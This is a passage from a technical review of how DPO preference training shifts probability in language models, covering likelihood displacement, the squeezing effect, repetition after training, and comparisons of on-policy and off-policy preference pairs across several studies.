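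Displacement can also change what a model does. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. The model wrote both responses in each pair, and in over 70% of pairs both were refusals. DPO lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall, which supports the idea that pairs with similar responses caused it. Although the experiment doesn't involve repetition, it shows that training on two acceptable responses can make a model produce text that is in neither.

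### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) give a more specific account of where the probability goes. They begin with only the part of the update that pushes probability down, in a simplified model that predicts one token from a fixed hidden state and trains only its output layer. A step of size one against a token lowers its logit by one minus its probability. The same step raises each other token's logit by that other token's probability, so among the other tokens, the logits of those that were already likely rise the most.

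Suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the first row below. A step against token D raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09 and lowers the logit of D by 0.99. Applying the softmax function then gives the probabilities in the second row. The third row shows the probabilities after a step of the same size against A instead.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
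| After a step against D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Token D had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the 0.10 that token A gained came from B and C, which the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The step against A instead spread probability over the other tokens.

A single inequality separates the two cases. For a small step against token y, a bystander with probability p gains only if

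p > (sum of the squares of all the probabilities) − (probability of y)

The squares in the example add up to 0.54. When a step pushes D down, the threshold is therefore 0.53, and only A gains because only A exceeds it. When a step pushes A down, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more peaked and when the token being pushed down is less likely. Ren and Sutherland report both trends, and they prove that the most likely of the other tokens always gains.

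The effect comes from the softmax function, so it is not specific to DPO. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for reinforcement learning. When an update lowers the probability of a sampled token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the top-ranked alternative gains most.

### Where the two parts cancel

DPO always applies the downward part together with the upward part, which weakens the argument considerably. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens that follow the same text. The downward part raises each bystander's logit by its probability, and the upward part lowers it by the same amount, so the bystanders' logits do not change. The chosen token's logit rises by one, and the rejected token's falls by one.

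If B is the chosen token in the example and D the rejected one, the four probabilities become 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003, so the leading token has lost probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token cannot lose probability in this setting, so squeezing in the simplified model cannot by itself explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two parts cancel when the preceding text is identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when it differs.

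Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives an example of two responses that begin "I think" and "I don't believe". Both start with "I", so the two parts of the update cancel completely at that token. The next tokens, "think" and "don't", differ but follow the same text, so the bystander terms cancel there too. From the third token onwards, the preceding texts differ, and so do the hidden states.

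The simplified model shows what happens next. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states at one position in the chosen and rejected responses, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be a bystander's probabilities there. At any other point in any text, with hidden state h, a step of size one changes that bystander's logit by

(h⁻ · h) p⁻ − (h⁺ · h) p⁺

If h⁺ and h⁻ are equal, so are p⁺ and p⁻, and the result is zero. If they differ, the downward part is stronger wherever h is more similar to h⁻ than to h⁺, and likely tokens gain probability there. All texts use the same output layer, so the change can affect prompts and responses that are not in any pair. Squeezing under DPO therefore depends on the part of each response after the two diverge, and on the parameters that different texts share.

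Ren tested whether the cancellation is incomplete in practice. He trained a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens to predict each token from the one before it, using random sequences of equal length as chosen and rejected examples. The model's predictions became flatter when he trained it on the chosen sequences alone, but noticeably more peaked when he trained it on both with equal and opposite steps.

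His explanation is that each upward push raises the probability of a particular token, and over many examples these increases spread across the vocabulary. The downward pushes also hit scattered tokens, but each one adds probability to whichever token is already the most likely. The experiment confirms that paired updates can sharpen predictions. However, random sequences have no grammar or meaning, so the result provides little evidence about the size of the effect in language.

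### Does confidence in the top token rise?

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real language models by running DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, using Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Throughout training, they measured the log-probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rewordings of both, answers to other questions, and strings of random words. All of them had become less likely by the later stages of training.

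The researchers then checked whether the missing probability had moved to the model's own top choices. At each position in a chosen response, they gave the model the true preceding text and recorded the log-probability of its top-ranked token (the argmax). The sum of these values over the response rose from −113 to −63 during eight passes through the data. For a response of 100 tokens, that would mean the top token's typical probability rose from 32% to 53%. Ren's thesis reports a similar rise when random words replaced the chosen response, so the effect was not limited to sensible text.

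The probability of the top choices measures how peaked the model's predictions are. The model would not write the sequence of top choices itself, because each choice follows the words of the chosen response rather than the model's previous choice. The sequence may not even be grammatical. The measurement also covers the whole DPO update, so it cannot show that pushing down the rejected response caused the rise.

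Two comparisons still suggest that the downward part of DPO's update causes the fall. At the same learning rate, the probability of most responses fell much faster under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning, which has no downward part. The fall was also steeper when the model had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Extra fine-tuning makes predictions more peaked, which is when the simplified model predicts more squeezing.

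### From confident tokens to loops

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why models repeat phrases after preference training, because it makes predictions more peaked and so brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. Even a modest rise in each token's probability could make a loop much more likely to continue, as in Fu and colleagues' model of cycles. Jian and colleagues also list repetitive responses as a possible result of probability moving to a model's most likely output.

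The link between this rise in confidence and repetition remains a hypothesis. Ren and Sutherland measured confidence after the words of the chosen responses, whereas a loop depends on confidence after the model has begun to repeat itself. Greater confidence can also be harmless. For example, a model may become more confident in the right answer to a sum, or in the token that ends its output, and neither change would make it loop. Ren's thesis includes examples of DPO-trained models repeating themselves, but isolated examples do not show that the repetition is linked to the rise in confidence.

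Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and selected five correct and five incorrect ones for DPO, leaving out the model's most probable answer. During training, the correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The omitted answer also became more likely, as squeezing predicts. But it may have resembled the correct ones, since they all answered the same short question, and the part of the DPO update that raises their probability could have raised its probability too.

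### What happens when the downward part is weaker

Changing the downward part gives a better test of its effects. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's contribution to the margin by a number between zero and one, which they call a gate:

gate = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

In the main version, s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. The gate falls from 0.99 when s is 0.20 to 0.02 when s is 0.02, so the downward part almost disappears once the response is very unlikely.

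| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate reversed the fall in the probability of the chosen responses and removed most of the fall for unrelated ones. Part of this improvement may have come from the smaller margin. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, is a fairer comparison because it ended with the same margin as the gated version. The gated version still kept the probabilities of both the chosen and the unrelated responses higher than IPO did.

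This is good evidence that pushing down already unlikely responses causes much of the collapse. It does not isolate that push completely, because the gate also makes the weight w shrink more slowly, which prolongs the upward part.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trace squeezing to the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes. They use the same simplified model and track the residual, the difference between the predicted probabilities and a target that gives one token a probability of 1. They split the residual into components along directions of different curvature. In one training step, a component e along a direction of curvature λ becomes approximately

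(1 − ηλ) · e

Every component shrinks when training raises the target token's probability, because the step size η is then positive. Lowering the probability makes η negative, so every component grows, fastest along the most curved directions. With η = −0.1 and constant curvature, a component with curvature 0.4 would grow sevenfold in 50 steps, while one with curvature 0.01 would grow by 5%.

The proposed remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update at slightly shifted parameters. The shift adds a term in λ² to the formula, so it acts mainly on the most curved directions. In a toy problem with three classes, Luo and colleagues first trained a model to predict one class, then trained it to lower the probability of a second. The first class gained probability, while the second and the untargeted third lost it. The usual shift made this effect worse, and a shift in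 the opposite direction suppressed it.

The practical version of Luo and colleagues' method shifts only the output layer, which adds little computation. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident response from becoming more probable. However, Luo and colleagues treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing and analyse the upward and downward parts separately, so their equations do not show how much squeezing remains when the two parts partly cancel.

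### Does the downward part decide what the model ends up writing?

A single step can squeeze probability onto the top token without determining the result of a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They trained a model, recorded its final answers to new prompts under greedy decoding, and then calculated whether an update at each of several earlier points in training would make those answers more or less likely. Because gradients add up, they could do this separately for the upward and downward parts of the update, which tracking probabilities alone does not allow.

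A method that only pushes unwanted responses down moved the model towards its eventual answers throughout training, which is consistent with the squeezing account. For prompts like those in the training data, DPO's upward part moved Pythia-2.8B towards its final answers, while its downward part had no clear effect of this kind. For prompts from a related but different dataset, the downward part worked against the final answers early in training and towards them only later. A Qwen model showed a similar late change on such prompts.

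The downward part was also useful while it opposed the final answers. Removing it early in training lowered the model's win rate, so Wang and colleagues compare its early role to regularisation, which keeps a model from following its training examples too closely. They got higher win rates than standard DPO with a schedule that moves gradually from the upward part to the downward part.

These results suggest that squeezing does not have a constant effect or explain everything a DPO-trained model writes. The late change does fit one prediction of the squeezing account, that the effect is stronger once the rejected responses have become unlikely. Wang and colleagues tuned their settings for stable training, so their runs may not have reached the collapse that Mouiche and Bahi observed.

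## Does DPO on pre-generated pairs make models repeat more?

DPO has made models repeat themselves more in some experiments, but few researchers have counted repetition before and after training. The most detailed count comes from a project in which new pairs were generated every round. Researchers who trained on pre-generated pairs have mostly given examples of repetition without reporting how often it occurred, or measured how much a model's answers differed from one another.

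### The largest measured rise

Zhao and colleagues trained models to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal state and found that repetition rose along with accuracy. When each model read its own internal states, Mistral Small 24B gained less accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B and became more repetitive. Mistral's gist score rose from 0.438 to 0.572 over four rounds of DPO, a gain of 0.134 compared with Llama's 0.178.

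The researchers also trained two smaller Qwen models to read the internal states of the larger ones. The table gives the share of outputs that were heavily repetitive, meaning that at least half of their four-word runs were repeats. The average length in words is in brackets.

| Source of the internal states | Model in training | Before DPO | After one round | After four or five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
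| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% (27) | 16.3% (43) | 28.4% (49) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5% (29) | 10.8% (41) | 36.6% (48) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.9% (29) | 5.0% (35) | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral Small 24B | 0.3% (26) | 30.1% (39) | 55.5% (47) |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.5% (28) | 2.0% (30) | 30.3% (49) |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4% (28) | 4.7% (38) | 22.9% (52) |

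Repetition rose in every combination, so no single model accounts for it. Longer outputs explain only part of the rise. After one round, Mistral and Qwen3-0.6B wrote reconstructions of almost the same length from the same internal states, but Mistral's were more than six times as likely to be heavily repetitive.

Reconstructions could also improve without much repetition. In Qwen3-4B's first round on Mistral's internal states, the average of its gist and detail scores rose from 0.411 to 0.503, while heavy repetition reached only 2.0%. After four more rounds, the score was 0.638 and heavy repetition was 30.3%.

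This measure misses some repetition. Given the internal state for a summary about a 17-year-old with chest pain, the Llama model wrote "symptoms of painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms of", which uses "symptoms" four times but repeats no four-word sequence.

Different inputs almost never led to identical outputs. Exact duplicates fell from 0.1% to zero for Llama and from 0.3% to 0.1% for Mistral, although this count would not include stock phrases that recurred in otherwise different outputs. Zhao and colleagues consider duplicates the more serious fault because they would mean the model was ignoring its input. They accept some repetition within an output if the information survives.

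Outputs sometimes lost information after DPO. On Wikipedia texts, the Llama model's detail score fell, and heavily repetitive outputs accounted for about 70% of the fall despite making up only about 13% of the total.

### Why the reconstructions became repetitive

Zhao and colleagues do not explain why repetition grew, but their set-up narrows the possible causes. The scoring did not penalise repetition directly and left little room for an indirect penalty. A judge model graded the answers without seeing the reconstruction, so repetition could lower the grade only if it confused the model answering the questions. The score for names and numbers compared lists with duplicates removed, so a name that appeared ten times counted once.

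When the researchers built the pairs, they allowed heavily repetitive reconstructions as rejected responses but never as chosen ones. The models therefore cannot have learned heavy repetition by copying chosen responses, and any pair with a repetitive rejected response should have discouraged it. But the filter still allowed milder repetition. A reconstruction in which 40% of the four-word runs were repeats could be chosen if it scored well, and training could then exaggerate the repetition.

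Shorter experiments give some evidence about the cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for one round to read its own internal states, using several scoring rules.

| Training | Gist score | Heavily repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.254 | 0.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses only | 0.257 | 0.6% |
| DPO, standard scoring | 0.334 | 4.6% |
| DPO, gist only | 0.363 | 3.1% |
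| DPO, gist with some weight on names and numbers | 0.344 | 1.3% |
| DPO, most weight on names and numbers | 0.311 | 7.4% |
| DPO, BERTScore only | 0.247 | 0.0% |

The models in the second and third rows were trained on the same chosen responses. Fine-tuning on these alone did not increase repetition, whereas DPO, which also made the rejected responses less likely, raised it almost sixfold. This suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than the content of the chosen ones. But fine-tuning barely changed the gist score, so it may have changed the model too little to make it repetitive.

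Repetition also varied with the scoring rule. It was lower when the gist score gave some weight to names and numbers, but higher when they had most of the weight. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,560 test texts, so some of these differences may be chance. With BERTScore, which compares the wording of two texts using a neural network's representations of their words, DPO eliminated heavy repetition but did not improve the reconstructions. DPO evidently does not make every model more repetitive, at least over one round.

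Stale pairs are hard to rule out. Each round began with new pairs, but training made up to six passes over them, and by the later passes the model differed from the version that generated them. The experiment therefore falls between training on fixed pairs and fully on-policy training.

### Examples from training on fixed pairs

Ren and Sutherland used fixed pairs, and their trained models sometimes produced degenerate answers. They show two examples and refer to the repetitive text that Holtzman and colleagues described, but they do not report how often such answers occurred. Ren's thesis reprints the same examples and describes such outputs as usually nonsense, so "degenerate" may cover incoherent text as well as repetitive text.

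The examples come from a test of a remedy for the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland reasoned that the effect would be weaker if the rejected responses were more likely when DPO began. They trained two versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. One had the usual supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the other was fine-tuned on both the chosen and the rejected responses, and both then had the same DPO.

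The second version ended with lower confidence in its top choices, as the squeezing account predicts. Ren and Sutherland also report that it produced degenerate answers less often, though both versions still produced some. They changed how likely the rejected responses were and kept the DPO stage the same, so this would be one of the best tests of whether squeezing causes repetition if they had published counts. One confounding factor is that the second version trained on twice as many responses before DPO.

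The researchers put 1,000 test questions to each model and left degenerate answers out of the comparison. They still compared nearly 1,000 answers, so at most a small minority were degenerate. After four passes of DPO, the version with extra fine-tuning won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. Those win rates do not count degenerate answers against either model.

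### Repetition at the end of an answer

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that DPO could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer ("tail repetition") or stop abruptly. Meta's developers attributed both faults to special formatting tokens, such as headers that mark who is speaking and the token that ends a response.

These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response. The developers suggest that DPO therefore trains the model to raise and lower their probability at once.

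The position of a token affects how serious this conflict can be. A header straight after the prompt follows the same text in both responses, so the upward and downward parts of the update cancel. The token that ends the response follows different text in each, so DPO raises its probability after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one, even if both responses ended in the right place.

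A small change in the probability of stopping can have a large effect. Suppose a model has finished its answer and has a 90% chance of stopping at the end of each sentence. The chance that it runs on past three sentence ends is 0.1%. If the chance of stopping falls to 50%, the chance of running on rises to 12.5%. A model that continues with nothing left to add may well copy its earlier text, and Xu and colleagues found that each repeat makes another more likely. A rise in the probability of stopping would instead produce the abrupt endings that Meta's developers saw.

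The developers masked the formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. They also added a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the probability of those responses from falling. They do not report repetition rates with and without each change, so their account is an observation from development, not a measured effect.

In this case, the developers trained in several rounds and mainly used preference data from the most recent ones, which they had collected with their best models up to that point. Tail repetition can therefore occur even when the pairs are fairly recent.

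A more recent method extends masking to ordinary words. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of DPO that leaves frequent tokens out of the preference score but keeps them in the model's input. In one set of tests, the mask covered about 50 kinds of token. These tests mainly measured a reward model's score and the AlpacaEval win rate, so they do not show whether masking reduces repetition.

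### Likelihood and variety on fixed pairs

If greater confidence made models repeat themselves, repetition might increase as the chosen responses became very likely. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined how this likelihood relates to the quality and variety of a model's output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and the 35-billion-parameter Command R on fixed datasets, including about 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback. They compared DPO, IPO and a third method based on a hinge loss, trying six settings for each.

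The researchers measured quality by having each trained model answer 433 prompts and using a reward model to estimate how often its answers would beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's. This estimated win rate was usually highest when the chosen responses had intermediate likelihoods, and making them more likely did not reliably improve it. A very large likelihood gap between chosen and rejected responses could also reduce quality, especially after about 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO.

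Variety showed a clearer pattern. Within each method, models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood tended to produce more varied answers across prompts. Shi and colleagues measured this by counting distinct n-grams across all the answers, with a correction for length. Models with higher likelihoods tended to recall facts better. These correlations don't show that likelihood caused the differences, because changing a training setting can affect likelihood and variety separately.

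The study does not measure repetition within single answers, but the count of distinct n-grams rose during DPO training. It should have fallen if many answers had looped, so widespread looping is unlikely. A few badly repetitive answers could still have gone unnoticed in the average.

The researchers also tracked the entropy of the ten most likely tokens at each step. Entropy is highest when all ten are equally likely and zero when one has all the probability. Under DPO and IPO, it rose early in training and then fell, and quality often began to decline at the same point. The fall in entropy fits the squeezing account, since probability was gathering on fewer tokens, but the answers kept becoming more varied. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models had begun to favour irrelevant or nonsensical tokens, which would lower quality without necessarily causing repetition.

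They also tested DPO with the same kind of fine-tuning loss that Meta added. The loss had little effect on quality unless it changed the likelihood of the chosen responses, and raising that likelihood too far could lower quality. The loss may prevent likelihood displacement, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to prevent repetition by itself.

### Repeated rounds can make outputs less predictable at first

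In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained repeatedly on its own answers did not narrow steadily. They gave Qwen3-4B a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and ran several cycles of DPO. In each cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen responses, the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest model.

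This design should favour squeezing, because the rejected responses become less likely as the model moves away from its original style. The researchers measured the spread of the model's predictions with a quantity called the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(average of −(1/T) · Σ log p(token))

The sum runs over the T tokens of an answer, and the average covers five sampled answers to each prompt. The result, the branching factor, is roughly the number of plausible options at each step. If every token had a probability of 50%, the branching factor would be 2, and at 25% it would be 4.

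In the runs on superstitious optimism, the branching factor at first rose as the trait became stronger, meaning that the models became less predictable. In three runs, the branching factor fell sharply after the second or third cycle, and the text lost much of its coherence. Those runs used more pairs (120 or 160 per cycle) and a low β (0.025 or 0.05), which only weakly limits how far the model can move in each cycle. The sharp fall did not occur in runs with a higher β or fewer pairs.

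The late fall may be a sign of squeezing, but repetition could also cause it. A loop is easy to predict once it has started, so a model that loops for any reason will have a low branching factor. Measuring confidence before the first repeat would distinguish between these explanations.

Repetition also appeared in text that still seemed fairly coherent. With β at 0.1, a model trained towards a mystical tone began to write in short, parallel sentences, such as "Even if you don't answer. Even if you don't move." Its sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle, while a judge model's coherence score fell only slightly. Roe and colleagues call this style repetitive, but their evidence is samples and sentence lengths, not a count of repeated phrases.

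Some models that had only supervised fine-tuning on their predecessors' answers also became repetitive in these experiments, and collapsed more severely than the DPO models. Llama 3.3 70B repeated apologies, and Qwen3-4B sometimes repeated a single token. Supervised fine-tuning does not lower the probability of rejected responses as DPO does, so repeated training on a model's own outputs can cause loops without that mechanism. These collapses were rare and depended heavily on the amount of data and the random seed.

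### Telling the possible causes apart

If squeezing causes repetition, a model should become more confident in its top choices before it starts to repeat itself, and the effect should weaken when rejected responses are more likely or absent. Ren and Sutherland's extra fine-tuning supports this account, although they don't report how often the model repeated itself. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning control also fits, since repetition did not rise without rejected responses. Shi and colleagues observed a late fall in entropy, which shows probability concentrating on fewer tokens, but the answers also became more varied, which counts against a simple link to loops. None of these studies tracks confidence and repetition in the same outputs during training.

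If the scoring rule causes repetition, the repetition should depend on what earns a high score, and writing fresh pairs should not prevent it. The most relevant evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that repetition grew over rounds of fresh pairs and differed between scoring rules. Because of their filter, the models could not have copied heavy repetition directly, so under this explanation they must have exaggerated milder repetition or some related habit. Subtracting points for every repeated phrase, while keeping the rest of the training the same, would test this explanation.

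Conflicts over shared tokens should produce repetition mainly at the end of an answer, and masking those tokens should reduce it. Meta's account of Llama 3 is the only one here that addresses this cause directly. The same conflict might have contributed to repetition in the reconstructions, whose length nearly doubled in several cases, because a model that is less likely to stop has more room to repeat itself. The published figures cannot confirm this, because the share of repeated four-word runs does not show where in an output the repeats occurred.

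## Is the cause off-policy data, or DPO itself?

If off-policy pairs cause the repetition, replacing them with responses the current model has just written should stop it. If the DPO objective is the cause, fresh responses should only reduce it, because training still pushes down the probability of the rejected response in every pair.

The two explanations overlap, because the squeezing effect is stronger when the rejected response is unlikely, and off-policy responses often are. Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to the downward updates themselves. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, instead attributes it to "easy" rejected responses, whose influence DPO does not reduce enough. On that view, preference training is not inherently flawed, and better control of the downward updates would be enough to prevent the effect.

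Fresh sampling could also help for a reason unrelated to squeezing. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the DPO loss does not constrain a model outside its pairs. Suppose a prompt has one pair, and the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.1. If these fell to 0.003 and 0.001, the loss would be the same, and the remaining 99.6% could go to repetition loops. A fixed dataset would never correct this. With fresh sampling, the loops would turn up among the new responses, where a judge could reject them. But the judge has to penalise repetition. Zhao and colleagues used scoring that did not, and their models grew more repetitive over several rounds of fresh pairs.

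### Early comparisons

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates two features of preference training, sampling from the current model and making bad responses less likely. Ordinary DPO has only the second. Each feature improved results, and combining them worked best when good answers were unlikely under the reference model. In one task, the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, and training on more recent samples led to faster progress. When the reward favoured answers of average length, using more recent samples made little difference. The researchers measured reward and length but did not measure repetition.

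Off-policy data alone does not explain their probability measurements. In a small artificial task, the reference model supplied both responses in every pair. The chosen responses gained probability when there were few prompts, but lost it to responses outside the dataset when there were many. When Pythia-1.4B trained on AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability. By contrast, when Mistral 7B trained on responses from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it.

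Those last two runs also differed in model size and dataset, so they do not isolate the effect of where the responses came from. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a larger model can separate two responses more easily when they come from models of different ability. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause likelihood displacement. Two samples from one model are often alike, so on-policy data may cause displacement too.

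Tajwar and colleagues also argue that fresh sampling and downward updates are both "mode-seeking", meaning they concentrate probability on some good responses instead of covering all of them. They count this as an advantage because reward rises faster. Mode-seeking could also reduce variety, and fresh sampling would not prevent that.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that training on fresh samples worked clearly better than training on fixed data. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data could explain the gap alone. Models trained on fixed data were better at telling which response in a pair was better, but worse at writing responses, than models trained on fresh samples. A growing DPO margin is therefore weak evidence that a model writes well. The study compared general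 performance and did not single out repetition.

### Changing the source of each response

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, name three faults of DPO: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of training into mere suppression of those responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. They derive the first from the slopes of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

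(slope for rejected) / (slope for chosen) = −π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, the slope of the loss with respect to probability is 100 times as steep for the rejected response. This ratio overstates the imbalance in a real model, because DPO gives equal weight to the two log-probabilities. The researchers themselves calculated gradients of similar size for single tokens.

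They first tested the idea on a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, two of which never appeared in a pair. Responses that started with a probability of 12% represented on-policy data, and those that started at 2% represented off-policy data. When all the paired responses started at 12%, the chosen ones first gained probability, then lost it to the two unseen responses. This decline was still the mildest among the four combinations they tried. Because the dataset never changed, starting on-policy delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

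In the test on real models, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy alternatives were the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from a weaker Qwen model as rejected ones. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained Baichuan2-33B full marks on two test sets, and how the average log-probability per token changed.

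| Chosen response | Rejected response | Full marks | Change for chosen | Change for rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 44.5% | – | – |
| Model's own | Model's own | 47.5% | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset solution | Model's own | 44.2% | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Model's own | Qwen | 44.5% | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | 46.6% | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Training on the model's own responses gave the best score and the smallest fall in the probability of rejected responses. It was also the only condition in which the chosen responses lost probability, and the same was true of a 13-billion-parameter model. Likelihood displacement therefore does not require off-policy pairs. Scores also did not fall steadily as the off-policy share grew, because pairs with two off-policy responses worked better than pairs with one.

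The smaller model seemed to benefit more from pairs described as on-policy, although the 33-billion-parameter model had written the responses. It earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before DPO, 37.1% after training on those pairs, and 26.8% when both responses were off-policy. The smaller model gave the larger model's tokens a typical probability of about 40%, compared with about 18% for tokens in the dataset's solutions. The larger model gave its own tokens a typical probability of 70%. Responses may therefore only need to be close to what the model being trained would write. The sources also differed in quality and style, which could account for part of the result.

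Yan and colleagues did not measure repetition. Under their marking scheme, GPT-4 took a point off for very redundant working on simple problems, but it gave the same mark when a correct answer to a hard problem showed no working, so we can't tell from the scores which answers were repetitive.

The researchers also tried weakening the downward push on the rejected response by giving it a smaller β (0.08) than the chosen one (0.1). On one mathematics test set, the share of full marks rose from 29.9% to 30.1%. In a poetry task, lowering the rejected response's β further eventually made the results worse.

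### Separating freshness from quality

A response from a stronger model is usually less like the trained model's own writing, but it may also be better. Kim and colleagues changed both similarity and quality at once. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, then trained a second model from the same starting model, replacing the chosen responses with the best of several samples from the starting model, as ranked by a reward model. The second model beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons. A further round, with chosen responses from the second model, produced a third that beat the first in 58.6%. These gains are modest, and the main results cover reward and win rate, not repetition.

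Their theory gives one reason to doubt that fresh data preserves variety. In a simplified model where each response is a single number, they prove that repeated rounds of DPO converge on the correct answer if the sampling can produce every possible response. Each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. After t rounds, the variance of the responses is

σ_t² = βσ₀² / (β + 2tσ₀²)

With β at 0.1, the variance falls from 1 to 0.048 after one round and 0.012 after four. This drop is desirable when a prompt has one right answer, but not when it has many, as a request for a story does.

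*InCo-DPO* separates quality from similarity by measuring each. A reward model scores quality. The consistency weight scores similarity to the model's own writing:

weight = exp(average of log[p(token) / Σ p(v)²])

The average runs over the tokens of the response, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The sum is the expected probability of a token sampled from the model, so a response with a weight near 1 is about as likely as the model's own output.

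The method takes the first two to eight tokens from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and has the model being trained write the rest at a fairly low temperature. For example, one model would have declined to describe a personal event, but the opening "A few years ago" led it to give a full account. The table compares three sources of pairs. The last column is the AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

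| Model in training | Source of pairs | Reward | Consistency weight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Model's own | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen opening, own continuation | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Model's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen opening, own continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

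These two models' own pairs beat Qwen's by only one to three percentage points. The choice of outside model could matter more. With responses from Athene-70B, the Gemma model's win rate was 57.2%. A Mistral model with less previous training did clearly better with Qwen's pairs than with its own. The researchers suggest that the quality of the responses mattered more than their unfamiliarity in that case. They did not measure repetition, so a mixture that improves the win rate could still make loops more common.

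### Making rejected responses likely before DPO

Ren and Sutherland's extra fine-tuning on the rejected responses makes the existing pairs more likely under the model without replacing them. Ren's thesis reports how often two AI judges preferred the resulting model to one fine-tuned only on the chosen responses.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
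| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the model with the extra fine-tuning was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. During DPO, it overtook the other model, although the judges disagreed about how large its lead was, and the lead shrank after the fourth pass. Both models still produced some degenerate text, which these win rates leave out.

The fine-tuning only partly fixed the problem, but this isn't evidence against off-policy data being the only cause. The fine-tuning made the rejected responses more likely without making them fully on-policy, and DPO then lowered their probability again over several passes. The result does suggest that a response's current probability under the model matters, as well as which model wrote it.

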